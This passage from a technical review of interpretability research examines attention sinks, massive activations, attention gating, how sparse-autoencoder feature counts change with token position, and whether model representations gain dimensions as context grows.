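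Training seems to determine at least part of this. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters with and without a start marker fixed in the first position. With the marker, 91% of heads gave it at least 30% of their attention. Deleting the marker after training reduced the share of such heads to nearly zero and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. In a model trained without a fixed marker, 65% of heads used whichever token came first as a sink. This doesn't fully settle the disagreement, since both of the other studies included Llama 3 models. However, one counted massive activations and the other measured attention, and the two do not always occur together.

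### Whether the sink stores what the model has read

Unlike the activations of later tokens, the activation of a start marker in first position cannot store any of the text that follows it, because the marker attends only to itself. Its activation was identical across prompts in both Mistral-7B and Llama-3.2-3B.

*Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* also tests sinks, using a probe trained to identify the topic of a Wikipedia passage from the activation at a single position. The 64 passages were on four topics, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. At the strongest sinks in Qwen2.5-3B, which received 95% to 99% of a head's attention, the probe was right 22% of the time. At the most informative positions, which were in Mistral-7B and received less than 1% of the attention, it was right about 40% of the time.

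With only 64 passages, this test is imprecise. In other measurements in the same paper, the probe's accuracy at positions zero and eight ranged from 31% to 37%. One of the 31% results was for the start marker of Llama-3.2-1B, whose activation can't vary with the topic, so the probe can evidently score six points above chance without any information about the topic. The argument from what the first token can attend to is much stronger evidence than the probe.

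That argument doesn't cover sinks in the middle of a text, such as full stops, because they can attend to everything before them. But Sun and colleagues found that the activations of different sink tokens pointed in nearly the same direction once the massive activations appeared. Normalisation shrinks any information these tokens carry about the text, so later attention layers can use little of it.

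An attention sink can affect the computation by passing on a constant signal. In Llama-3.2-1B, the 10% of heads that attend most to the first token write similar outputs in different texts, with an average cosine similarity of 0.66 at position 64, compared with 0.14 for the 10% that attend least. Qwen2.5-3B has no start marker, so its first token varies. In an experiment that changed only that token across 300 prompts, its identity explained 91% of the variation along the main direction of one head's output. The sink in this model therefore spreads information about the first token through the text, but the amount of information is fixed from the start.

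### Large norms without sinks, and sinks without large norms

Several experiments have changed either the first token's norm or the attention it attracts without changing the other much, so the norm is not a reliable measure of that attention. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced the normalisation in GPT-2 models with a fixed scaling, one piece at a time, and fine-tuned the model along the way. In GPT-2 Medium, the first token's norm then stayed between about 300 and 500 instead of rising to 3,600. The share of heads that gave the first token at least 30% of their attention fell only from 55.3% to 45.3%.

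GPT-2 had learned its sinks before this treatment, so the result shows only that sinks can survive without the large norm. Sun and colleagues showed that sinks can also form without it by training Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch. They measured the sink ratio, the share of heads with a strong sink. In the standard model, the largest activation was 3,818 and the sink ratio was 46.0%. An extra normalisation step on the output of each block cut the largest activation to 520, but the sink ratio was still 44.7%. Replacing normalisation with a function that limits each coordinate separately cut the largest activation to 153 and raised the sink ratio to 61.0%.

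Massive activations can grow while attention sinks weaken. When Sun and colleagues turned off weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, the largest activation more than tripled to 12,275 and the sink ratio fell to 33.8%. Massive activations are one way for a model to give the first token a distinctive key, and once that key is distinctive enough, making the activations larger does little to strengthen the sink.

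### Why models learn to use sinks

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks keep the model from mixing its tokens together too much. Each attention layer replaces part of a token's activation with an average over other tokens, and after many layers the activations could become too similar to be useful. They bound how strongly one token can affect another by adding up the paths between them through the network, weighting each path by the product of the attention weights along it. If every head gives half its attention to the sink, the total weight of paths through other tokens after three attention steps is an eighth of what it would be without a sink. If the sink gets 80%, the total is less than 1% of what it would be.

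On this account, larger models and models trained on longer texts should have stronger sinks. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that gave the start marker at least 80% of their attention was 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. Barbero and colleagues also trained models of about 120 million parameters on sequences of different lengths, using 5 billion tokens for each model. The models trained on 128-token sequences formed almost no sinks. Those trained on longer sequences formed many more, until the increase levelled off. All the models reached a similar loss.

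When one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B was changed from "greatest" to "best", the effect spread much further through the activations if the prompt had no start marker. This fits the theory, but it is weaker evidence than the training runs. Gemma had learned to rely on the marker, so removing it made the input unusual and could have disrupted the model in many ways at once.

Sun and colleagues instead propose that sinks let a head ignore distant text when nearby words are enough to make a prediction. They trained models in which only some positions in each sequence counted towards the loss.

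| Positions that counted | Sink ratio | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 42.1% | 5,411 | 12.4 |
| 1 to 1,024 | 46.3% | 4,442 | 10.6 |
| 1 to 4,096 | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 8.0% | 42,365 | 10.1 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 1.2% | 7,193 | 10.6 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 5.8% | 30,634 | 10.0 |

Raising the maximum length from 256 to 4,096 barely changed the sink ratio, but excluding early positions from the loss made it collapse. Reduced training signal doesn't explain the collapse, because the runs that computed the loss on positions 1,024 to 5,120 and 2,048 to 6,144 trained on about as many positions as the standard run, and their perplexity was as good or slightly better. The massive activations mostly grew about tenfold, so the norm and the sink again moved in opposite directions.

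The results of the two studies are easier to reconcile than their explanations. Barbero and colleagues lengthened their sequences but kept the early positions in the loss, and also saw the effect level off. Their 128-token models fit the account of Sun and colleagues too, because these models have hardly any distant text to ignore. But if sinks are necessary to prevent excessive mixing, they should matter most in models trained only at positions beyond 1,024, yet those models predicted text just as well with few sinks.

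The mixing account could still hold if these models limit mixing in another way. When the first 1,023 positions don't count towards the loss, a model could use any of them as a sink, and a ratio that counts only attention to the first token would miss this. Measuring attention to all the early positions could test this possibility. Without that measurement, the evidence favours the view that sinks are learned because they are useful, not because they are necessary, and that they depend on which predictions count towards the loss.

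Rizwan and colleagues found further support for this view, though in models with only about one million parameters. The first token received 31.6% of attention when the loss covered every position, but 4.9% when the loss covered only the answer to a final question. Accuracy on the question was similar, at 32% and 33%, but neither model had learned the task well, since guessing among the possible answers in the text would have scored 25%. The three runs with the full loss ranged from 8.9% to 45.5%, so the drop is informative but its exact size is uncertain.

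### How attention thins out

Suppose a head gives half its attention to the sink and spreads the rest evenly over the other tokens. In a text of 1,000 tokens, each other token gets 0.5/999, or about 0.05% of the attention. In a text of a million tokens, each gets about 0.00005%, a thousand times less. The sink halves the share of every other token at both lengths, and the thousandfold drop comes from the number of tokens. This calculation therefore doesn't support Rizwan and colleagues' suggestion that a sink with a fixed share does more harm in a longer text.

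A head can escape this dilution if it scores one token far enough above the rest. In a text of n tokens, if one token's score is g higher than the others and the others are equal, softmax gives that token a weight of e^g/(e^g + n − 1).

| Lead in score | Weight at 1,000 tokens | Weight at 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.9% | 0.015% |
| 10 | 95.7% | 2.2% |
| 15 | 99.97% | 76.6% |
| 20 | Nearly 100% | 99.8% |

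If an attention head scores the relevant token 20 points above every other token, it works almost equally well at 1,000 tokens and at a million. A head with a lead of 10 points looks just as selective at 1,000 tokens, but at a million it gives nearly all its attention to irrelevant text. Barbero and colleagues cite a proof by Veličković and colleagues that attention in a trained model cannot stay sharp as the text keeps getting longer, because a finite vocabulary limits how far apart the scores can be.

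The same arithmetic applies to the sink, which also has a lead in score. If its score is 10 higher than the other tokens' scores, a head gives it 96% of its attention at 1,000 tokens and 2% at a million. At the longer length, most of the head's attention would go to the text even if none of it was relevant, and the head would add an average of the text to the residual stream instead of almost nothing.

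A fall in the sink's share of attention late in a text is poor evidence that heads are retrieving more from other tokens. In the small models of Rizwan and colleagues, the first token's share fell from 31.6% to 12.6% as the text grew from 96 to 768 tokens. An even split would have given it 1.0% and 0.13%, so its share rose from about 30 times an even split to about 97 times. Whether the sink seems to weaken or strengthen therefore depends on the measure. The models had also trained only on 96-token sequences, so some of the change could come from the unfamiliar length. Comparing the sink's attention score with those of other tokens would separate a change in how strongly the head favors the sink from the effect of adding more tokens.

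Attention is diluted fastest at the start of a text, because going from 5 to 10 tokens dilutes it as much as going from 50,000 to 100,000. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* measured how much of the variation in attention is explained by a token's absolute position, beyond what is explained by the token's distance from the one it attends to. In Llama-3.2-3B, absolute position explained 30% of the variation over the first five positions but only 0.3% between positions 200 and 256. A comparison of "early" and "late" attention can therefore depend heavily on whether the early sample includes the first 25 or so tokens.

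### Models with little need for a sink

If heads use sinks to avoid writing anything, a model with another way to do this shouldn't need them. Qiu and colleagues tested this by adding a gate after attention:

output = y × sigmoid(Wx),

where y is the head's weighted average of value vectors, x is the current token's normalised activation and W is a learned matrix. The sigmoid function gives a number between 0 and 1 for each coordinate of y. When these numbers are near zero, the head adds almost nothing, wherever it attends.

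The gate cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the largest activation, averaged over layers, from 1,053 to 94. Prediction also improved slightly. The gate was nearly closed most of the time, letting through 11.6% of the signal on average. A version that always let through at least half the signal left the first token with 45.1% of attention, and a fixed gate that ignored the input left it with 36.4%. The gate therefore has to be able to close in response to the current token. Gating the value vectors before they were averaged brought the largest activation down to 125 but left 29.7% of attention on the first token.

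Sun and colleagues repeated the test in their 7-billion-parameter models. A separate gate for each head cut the sink ratio from 46.0% to 6.4%. A gate that depended only on the token's position left it at 41.1%, which suggests that a head's need to be inactive depends more on the text's content than on position. Rizwan and colleagues saw the ratio fall only from 31.6% to 26.1% in their tiny models, well within the variation between runs. Their gates let through 68.6% on average, so they had not learned to close, and the result is weak evidence about gates in large models.

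Gating also helped models handle long texts, but only texts longer than those they had trained on. On the long-context benchmark RULER, Qiu and colleagues' models scored 79.8 with the gate and 79.5 without it at 32,000 tokens, the longest texts in their training, so sinks were apparently harmless at lengths seen in training. When Qiu and colleagues rescaled the position encoding to let the models read up to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 at that length and the ordinary one 31.7. They suggest that an ordinary model's sinks can't adjust when the position encoding changes, but they have no theory that explains it.

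Hybrid models reduce the role of sinks further, because their recurrent layers have no softmax weights that must sum to one. Kimi K3, which has a context of one million tokens, uses recurrent Kimi Delta Attention in 69 of its 93 layers and gated full attention in the other 24, according to Rizwan and colleagues' summary of its technical report. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model with three recurrent layers of the same kind for every full-attention layer. The share of attention on the first token is undefined in recurrent layers, so an average for Kimi K3 would cover only about a quarter of its layers.

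According to Rizwan and colleagues, the Kimi K3 report gives benchmark scores but no measurements of attention sinks. Their own small hybrid models can't substitute for those measurements, because they used a simplified recurrent layer and scored below chance on the retrieval task. The researchers have instead published a plan to test Kimi K3 itself at seven context lengths from 4,000 to one million tokens. They will count the sink as resolved if the first token gets less than 5% of attention at every length, and as unresolved if it gets more than 20% at any length.

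## Whether more features are active at later positions

A sparse autoencoder gives a direct count, called L0, of the features active in an activation, which can't be determined from the activation's norm or the attention pattern. Few researchers have published L0 by position. In the measurement that extends furthest into a text, L0 rises by a tenth over 8,192 tokens, but several things other than added content could explain the rise.

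### Error and feature counts by position

In 2024, Gao and colleagues found that later tokens were harder to reconstruct than earlier ones and guessed that later tokens contain more features. Their SAE activated the same number of features for every token (a fixed L0), so the reconstruction error was their only evidence for this. Their contexts were also only 64 tokens long.

Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, tracked the error over 1,024 tokens in the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B. It started close to zero and rose quickly over the first few tokens. For attention outputs, it was almost flat after 100 tokens. For MLP outputs, it peaked around the tenth token and then fell slightly. For the residual stream, it kept rising, but ever more slowly. They suggest that attention is most useful when there is a lot of earlier text to draw on, while MLPs mostly process local patterns such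 as short phrases.

The low error at the start probably also has a simpler cause. The first token after the start marker can attend only to the marker and itself, so its activation can take only one value for each vocabulary entry. Common openings recur often in the training data, and a dictionary of 131,000 features can almost memorise them. The number of possible contexts multiplies with each further token, so memorising soon stops working. This would make the error rise steeply at first even if every token had the same number of features.

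He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, measured L0, the number of active features per token, on much longer texts. They trained SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B to keep the 50 strongest features per token, using documents cut to 1,024 tokens. They then replaced this fixed number with a threshold that let through 50 features on average, so the count could vary. They tested the SAEs on 166 documents from L-Eval, a long-context benchmark, cut to 8,192 tokens. Over the last 1,024 tokens, L0 averaged 55 and the reconstruction error was 12% higher than on the training data. The decline in reconstruction quality had levelled off by then.

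Studies of newer dictionaries have not extended this measurement. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers the larger Gemma 3 family but tests on 1,024-token sequences and averages over positions. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) uses documents of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens but averages each document's activations before encoding them, so it gives no count of active features per position. Nobody seems to have published L0 by position for an SAE trained on texts of that length.

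By contrast, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* that the number of active MLP neurons was highest for the very first tokens of a sequence and then fell steeply. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a penalty that keeps most of these neurons at zero, and on average fewer than 30 of the 5,632 neurons in a layer were active on a token. They suggest that the model does more work where it has no earlier text to help it.

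The number of active features could still rise with position in the residual stream, because active neurons measure what an MLP adds at one layer, while the residual stream also contains what attention has brought in. But this result makes error a less reliable proxy for how many features are active, since the first few tokens had the most active neurons in this model but the lowest error for MLP outputs in Gemma 2 9B.

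### Why later tokens could be harder to reconstruct

If an SAE keeps a fixed number of features per token, its error rises as more features are active. Suppose it keeps 32 and recovers each one perfectly. If an activation is made of 40 equally strong, nearly perpendicular features, the reconstruction misses 8 of them, or about 20% of the activation's squared length. With 50 features, it misses 18, or about 36%.

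The error can also rise when the number of active features stays the same. If 64 features are active and half are twice as strong as the others, the 32 strongest account for 80% of the squared length, so the SAE again misses 20%. If all 64 become equally strong, it misses 50%. So if a model's strongest features weaken late in a text, the error would rise as if more features had become active.

The dictionary may also fit late activations badly because its training data included none like them. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that the features of an optimal dictionary must satisfy on the data it describes. For example, no feature can be active only when some other feature is active. Real SAEs satisfied these conditions on their training data but increasingly violated them as the test data became less similar to it. He et al. tested at up to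 eight times the training length, so some loss of quality was likely regardless of what the activations contained.

There is also evidence that part of the error is leftover context. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) studied ordinary SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. After a feature had been active, later activations still pointed along its direction more than usual. This signal faded more slowly in real documents than in a control made of sentences from different documents. The researchers then added a weighted copy of the features active some tokens earlier to each token's reconstruction. In real documents this removed part of the error, though less as the distance between the tokens grew. Features taken from the control texts did not reduce the error.

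An SAE can therefore leave out context that the activation still contains, which partly supports the guess by Gao and colleagues. But Luo and colleagues measured how a signal fades with distance from the token that triggered it, and did not show that leftover signal builds up as the text gets longer.

### What a rise from 50 to 55 could mean

Five extra features would be hard to see in the norm. If norm ≈ a·√k, going from 50 to 55 equally strong features lengthens the activation by about 5% (√(55/50) ≈ 1.049). Norms varied by 11% to 21% across generated tokens in the instruction-tuned models that Aparin and Gaintseva measured, so the flat norms they found are compatible with such a rise. The effect on later layers would also be small, because each feature would be about 5% weaker after normalisation.

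But a much smaller change in norm could produce the same rise in L0 with no new features. The SAEs in *Llama Scope* scale all activations by one fixed factor, so an activation with a larger norm tends to give higher readings for every feature. If the readings over a dictionary of 32,768 features followed an exponential distribution and 50 of them exceeded the threshold, increasing every reading by 1.5% would raise that number to 55. Real readings don't follow this distribution exactly, but many probably lie just below the threshold, where a small increase is enough for them to count as active.

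The kind of text may matter too. The baseline of 50 comes from SlimPajama, a broad mixture of web pages, books, papers and code, while the figure of 55 comes from L-Eval. Cetin and colleagues found that neuron counts varied widely between words. Fragments of web addresses had some of the lowest counts, and words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" had some of the highest. If SAE features behave similarly, a collection with more specific nouns could have a higher L0 at every position.

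A result from He and colleagues suggests that this is not the whole explanation. They also applied their SAEs to chat histories processed by the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. Both the text and the model were new to the SAEs, yet L0 rose significantly only in the last layer. A change of text therefore doesn't necessarily raise L0, but chats and L-Eval documents differ in too many ways for this result to settle the question.

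The baseline number of active features, L0, is chosen when an SAE is trained. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Sparse but Wrong* that an SAE whose L0 is too low merges features that tend to occur together, because this improves reconstruction when few features can be active. An L0 that is too high also leads to mixed features. They find that most commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is too low. If several related features become active late in a text, an SAE like this may count them as one, so it can understate the growth in active features as well as exaggerate it.

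The training penalty in *Gemma Scope 2* could also hide growth in the number of active features. It depends on the squared difference between a target and the number of features active on each activation. If the target is 50, training penalises two tokens with 40 and 60 active features, even though they average 50. This pushes the SAE towards the same count on every token. Its thresholds still let L0 vary, but a flat L0 across positions would be weak evidence that the model itself doesn't use more features at later positions.

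### Features that track position or change their meaning

Some of the features that add to the number active encode little besides a token's position. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied dense features, those active on more than 10% of tokens, mainly in Gemma 2 2B with the *Gemma Scope* dictionaries. For each dense feature, they measured how strongly activations pointed along its direction in 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens, and correlated this with the distance from the last full stop, the last newline and the start of the text.

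Some features became more or less active as each of these distances grew. Those tracking sentences and paragraphs were mostly in the first ten layers, while those tracking distance from the start of the text occurred throughout the model. *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?* (2026) also finds position-tracking features in a model trained on chemical formulas, mostly in early layers.

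A feature that turns on only late in a text raises L0 there by one. Five such features would raise L0 from, say, 50 to 55 if nothing else changed, though the activation would have gained only a rough measure of position. But many dense features come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions and together describe a single line. If one member of a pair is active early and the other late, L0 stays the same while the position signal changes. The effect on L0 depends on how the SAE divides up the signal, so researchers need to identify these features before interpreting the trend.

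Other dense features carry content that changes from text to text. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues call these context-binding features. One pair from layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The researchers steered the model along such pairs and had another language model judge which of the two ideas each continuation resembled. For the most responsive pairs, the judge rated 2% to 5% of cases unclear when given examples from the same text, but 53% to 80% when the examples came from other texts.

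If these features work as they seem to, one direction can stand for a different idea in every document, depending on the earlier text. Counting it as a single feature therefore misses most of what it conveys. However, the researchers couldn't rule out that each direction has one general meaning that is hard to put into words.

An experiment on layer 25 suggests that dense features reflect something in the model and are not just artefacts. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues removed the directions of all dense features from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense features, but they still appeared when the researchers instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary features. The researchers have explained less than half of the dense features, so the share of L0 due to position is still unknown. McDougall and colleagues can eliminate features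 active on more than 10% of tokens by penalising them during training. This makes the count of active features easier to interpret, but the SAE then has to represent the same signals with rarer features or leave them in the reconstruction error.

### Translated texts share more features as they get longer

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) compared the features active in a text with those active in its translation. It measured overlap as the number of features active in both, divided by the number active in either. The overlap rose with the length of the samples.

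The researchers considered two explanations. The measure might increasingly pick up features unrelated to meaning, such as weak misfires or features for position in the text. Or the model's representation of the meaning might become fuller and more similar across languages as it processes more text. To decide between these, they compared the first sentences of matching English and French paragraphs, then did the same with the last sentences. The last sentences usually overlapped more, even though they were not longer on average than the first.

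This result alone doesn't rule out position features, because both last sentences come late and could share features that mark late positions. A second comparison used sentences from unrelated English and French texts. If features for late positions had inflated the overlap, unrelated last sentences should also have shared more features than unrelated first sentences, but they usually shared fewer. Together, the two results favour the second explanation, although Anthropic asks readers to treat such notes as preliminary.

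But a richer representation doesn't have to contain more features. In this invented example, the overlap changes in the observed directions whether or not the number of features rises.

| | Features per sentence | Overlap of translations | Overlap of unrelated sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 50 | 20 of 80 (25%) | 10 of 90 (11%) |
| Last sentence, five features added | 55 | 25 of 85 (29%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
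| Last sentence, ten features replaced | 50 | 25 of 75 (33%) | 5 of 95 (5%) |

The second row adds five features specific to the meaning, which a sentence shares with its translations but not with unrelated sentences. The third row replaces five features tied to one language and five that occur in almost any text with ten features specific to the meaning. The published result is consistent with both rows, so it is good evidence that late activations carry more of the text's meaning, but not that the total number of features grows.

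### How long features would have to last

A feature stays active only if attention brings its information in again at each new token. If features still tend to stay active once they appear, the count rises at the start of a text and then levels off. With r new features per token that each last T tokens on average, it settles at

L0 = r × T.

If two new features become active at each token and stay active for 25 tokens on average, the number of active features (L0) levels off at 50. If their lifetimes follow an exponential distribution and none are active at the start, L0 reaches 95% of that level after about 75 tokens.

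This simple model fits the early rise and later flattening of the error in *Gemma Scope*. In this model, L0 would keep rising between positions 1,000 and 8,000 only if some features lasted for thousands of tokens and accumulated without displacing others. A feature for the document's language can last that long, but it is active from the first sentence, so it doesn't add to later growth. Features for one topic often turn off when the next topic begins, which leaves the count unchanged.

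Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured how similar activations in the same text remain as the distance between them grows. In Gemma 2 9B and other models, the similarity faded more slowly in deeper layers, where SAE features also stayed active for longer. Removing the long-lasting features reduced the similarity. Any slow growth in L0 should therefore be easiest to find in deep layers.

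### An experiment to separate the explanations

One could train three SAEs on the same layer of a model that can handle long texts, using texts of up to 1,024 tokens for the first, 8,192 for the second and 64,000 for the third. All three would use the same kinds of document and the same number of activations, with late positions well represented wherever the length allows. The penalty should fix only the average L0 over a large batch, so that it doesn't push individual tokens towards the same count. He and colleagues expect that a little extra training on long texts would adapt their existing SAEs, which would reduce the compute needed.

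The test passages would come from late in long documents. For each passage, the researchers would keep the last 100, 1,000, 8,000 or 64,000 tokens before it and delete everything earlier. The passage would stay the same, so its words could not explain a change in the number of active features. A second version would replace the preceding text with sentences from unrelated documents, like the control that Luo and colleagues used. Scaling every activation to the same norm before encoding would keep small differences in norm from affecting the count.

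| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Later activations contain more content | L0 rises even with an SAE trained at the full length, and rises more after the passage's own text than after unrelated sentences |
| The SAE fits long texts badly | L0 or the error rises with the SAE trained on short texts, but not with the one trained at the full length |
| Position-tracking features add to the count | L0 rises equally after both kinds of text, and stops rising when these features are left out |
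| Late text is of a different kind | L0 rises across whole documents but not for a fixed passage |

More than one explanation could be true, and comparing the conditions would show how much each contributes. The experiment could be small. If the change in L0 between two depths has a standard deviation of five features across passages, the average change over 100 passages has a standard error of 0.5. A rise of five features would then be easy to detect, and if the measured change were near zero, a true rise of more than about one feature in 50 would be unlikely.

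## Whether representations gain dimensions as context builds up

In November 2025, Lubana and colleagues reported that the intrinsic dimension of activations rises steadily with token position. They concluded that later activations contain more information, and that sparse autoencoders rest on wrong assumptions about text. The rise seems real, but they estimated it by comparing different texts, so it doesn't show how much information any single activation contains.

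### Measuring dimension at one position

The researchers ran Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on samples from the Pile, a large collection of English web pages, books, papers and code. At each position, they computed the cosine similarity between the activations of every pair of texts, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The estimate is

d = 1 / (average squared cosine similarity between two texts).

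This estimates the same quantity as the formula with the shares λ, but without finding the directions first. Lubana and colleagues chose it because the better-known estimators required too much computation or levelled off too early.

In both models, d rose with position but stayed nearly constant in the baseline with shuffled positions. This baseline is a weak check because shuffling gives every position the same mixture of early and late activations, so d has to stay flat.

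The estimate could also rise for a reason unrelated to the number of directions in use. The researchers did not subtract the average activation before comparing texts, so anything common to all texts counts as similarity. If a share s of the squared length lies along one common direction and the rest spreads evenly over k others, then

d = 1 / (s² + (1 − s)²/k).

With k = 1,000, d is about 25 when the share common to all texts is 20% and about 93 when it is 10%, so a modest fall in this share could nearly quadruple the estimate. Subtracting the average activation at each position would rule out that possibility.

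### How an activation relates to earlier ones

Lubana and colleagues also measured autocorrelation, the similarity between an activation and earlier ones in the same text. For activations 5 to 20 tokens apart, the similarity at a given distance differed noticeably between positions. If the activations were stationary, meaning that their statistics didn't change with position, this similarity would be the same throughout the text. They are therefore non-stationary, and an average over all positions can misrepresent both the start and the end of a text.

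They then measured how much of an activation they could rebuild from a weighted sum of the activations before it, fitting the weights separately for each text. With 500 preceding tokens, these sums explained up to 80% of the variance between texts. This evidence comes from hundreds of tokens of context, far fewer than in a very long conversation.

The 80% measures how well past activations can be combined to reconstruct the current one, not how well they predict it. Reconstruction is easier because the procedure uses the current activation to choose the weights. Some of the fit also comes from having many vectors to combine. Activations in Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 dimensions, so 500 random directions would capture about 22% of a random vector's squared length. If activations were spread evenly over only 600 of those dimensions, 500 unrelated activations would capture about 83%. The 80% should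 therefore be compared with the baseline that the researchers plot, not with zero.

### The case against a constant number of features

Lubana and colleagues use these results to criticise sparse autoencoders. An SAE learns by minimising a sum over tokens,

Σₜ ( ‖xₜ − Dzₜ‖² + λR(zₜ) ),

where xₜ is the activation, D the dictionary, zₜ the feature strengths and R a penalty on active features. In Bayesian terms, minimising this sum means finding the most probable features under the prior

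P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λR(z₁)) × … × exp(−λR(z_T)).

Every token has the same factor and no factor links two tokens, so an SAE assumes that features at one token are independent of those at the next. It also assumes that the number of active features follows the same distribution at position 10 as at position 10,000. These assumptions don't fit activations that correlate with earlier ones and gain dimensions as context builds up.

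The assumption is a hard limit only for SAEs with a fixed L0. SAEs that penalise activity or fix only the average count are biased towards it, but their number of active features can still vary with the data, as in the rise from 50 to 55 that He and colleagues measured.

The paper also proves a result about SAEs that can use at most K features at a time. Suppose the activations near a given point can vary in m independent ways. If K is smaller than m and the SAE reconstructs the activations accurately, some activations very close to that point must use different sets of features.

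A two-dimensional example shows why. Suppose activations vary freely in a plane, and the SAE has one feature every 10 degrees but can use only one at a time. An activation at 44 degrees uses the 40-degree feature, and one at 46 degrees uses the 50-degree feature. The two activations differ by only 3.5% of their length but share no active feature. Reconstruction is still good, with a squared error of at most 0.8% of the squared length. An SAE allowed two features at a time could reproduce both activations exactly using the same perpendicular pair of features. The paper's main text also states the result for K equal to m, but the perpendicular pair is a counterexample, and the proof covers only K smaller than m.

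If context adds ways for activations to vary, an SAE that was adequate early in a text could start switching features late in it. Someone tracking a feature through a conversation would then see it turn off even though the activation had hardly changed. But the rise in d doesn't show that this happens, because the proof is about variation near one point, while d describes the whole collection of texts. Suppose each of 1,000 texts has its own single active feature, which varies only in strength. Then d is 1,000, but activations near any point vary in just one way, and an SAE with K = 1 reproduces them all without switching. Applying the proof to long contexts would require measuring the local dimension at each position.

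### More content, or more varied texts

The same gap affects the claim that later activations contain more, because the dimension can rise while L0 stays the same. In this invented example, the last column shows how much information one activation carries about which text it came from.

| What differs between texts | Active features per text | Estimated dimension | Information per activation |
|---|---|---|---|
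| The signs of 100 features that are always active | 100 | 100 | 100 bits |
| Which one of 100 features is active | 1 | 100 | 6.6 bits |
| Which one of 1,000 features is active | 1 | 1,000 | 10 bits |

From the second row to the third, the dimension grows tenfold, but each activation becomes only somewhat more informative, because it still identifies a single possibility, now out of 1,000 instead of 100.

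Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, measured something closer to the last column. Their autoencoder describes each activation with units that are either on or off, and they estimated the entropy of these descriptions across texts, in bits. They took activations from Llama-3.2-1B on 262,144 sentences from the Pile, at positions 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024. They trained a separate autoencoder for each layer and position, so a poor fit to unfamiliar late positions can't explain their results, as it might if they had used an ordinary SAE.

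The entropy rose with position and then levelled off, at later positions in deeper layers. Cho and colleagues suggest that each layer has a fixed capacity and discards or distorts whatever exceeds it. The entropy would also level off without such a limit if a few hundred tokens were enough to establish a text's subject and style, and further text added few distinctions useful for predicting the next word.

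In their second experiment, Cho and colleagues found that entropy can also fall as the context gets longer. They gave the model a varying number of film reviews labelled by sentiment, followed by a new review to judge, and measured the entropy at the final colon, just before the answer. With more examples, the answers were more accurate and the entropy was lower. They conclude that the examples help the model remove information that the task doesn't need.

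This counts against the idea that every stretch of text adds to the information that later activations carry. It also counts against the simplest version of the alternative, in which dimension rises just because longer texts can differ in more ways, since prompts with more examples can differ in more ways too. The measured dimension seems to depend on which differences between texts still matter at that token.

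To separate variety from load, one could put the same long document before each of 10,000 different short passages, then measure the dimension of the activations at the ends of the passages after subtracting their average. Because the document is always the same, it can't make the texts more varied. If the dimension rose as the document got longer, the model would be distinguishing the same passages in more ways. Differences between documents would explain a rise that appeared only when each passage had its own document.

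This test would miss any content that the shared document adds equally to every activation. A second experiment could measure such content by placing independent yes-or-no facts early in each text and training a probe for each fact at a late position. A probe that is right 90% of the time recovers about 0.53 bits, and because the facts are independent, the sum over all the probes is a lower bound on the information one activation contains about them. If the sum kept rising between texts with 10, 50 and 200 facts, single activations would be carrying more information. If it levelled off at the equivalent of ten facts, the rest would be staying in the key-value cache until needed.

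### Why more dimensions can go with more predictability

Activations can gain dimensions and still become easier to express through their past, because the dimension d measures variation across texts at one position, while the projection compares positions within one text. Suppose 80% of an activation's squared length lies along a direction for the text's subject, and the rest depends on the current word. Within a text, earlier activations contain the subject direction, so they account for about 80% of the next activation's squared length. Across texts, d depends mainly on how many subjects the model distinguishes. With 100 equally common subjects and 1,000 word directions, d is about 155. With 200 subjects, d rises to about 309, but each activation remains as predictable from its past as before.

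Distinguishing more kinds of text should also help a model predict the next word. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs*, varied how many preceding tokens a model could see and recorded the final layer's activation at the last token of at least 10,000 samples. In Llama-3.1-8B, the number of directions with substantial variance grew with context length, and it rose almost linearly as the prediction loss fell, whichever cut-off for "substantial" they used. They found a similar relationship between loss and estimated entropy in Qwen3-8B-Base and RecurrentGemma-9B, with correlations stronger than −0.99.

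Such high correlations are weak evidence of a link, because any two quantities that change smoothly with context length will correlate strongly. The entropy values are also rough, since 10,000 samples are very few for estimating a distribution in thousands of dimensions. The slope is more informative. In Llama-3.1-8B, the loss fell by only about 0.004 for each unit increase in measured entropy, so little of the added variety affected the prediction of the next word. Shi, Ma and colleagues point out that an activation may also hold information for later words.

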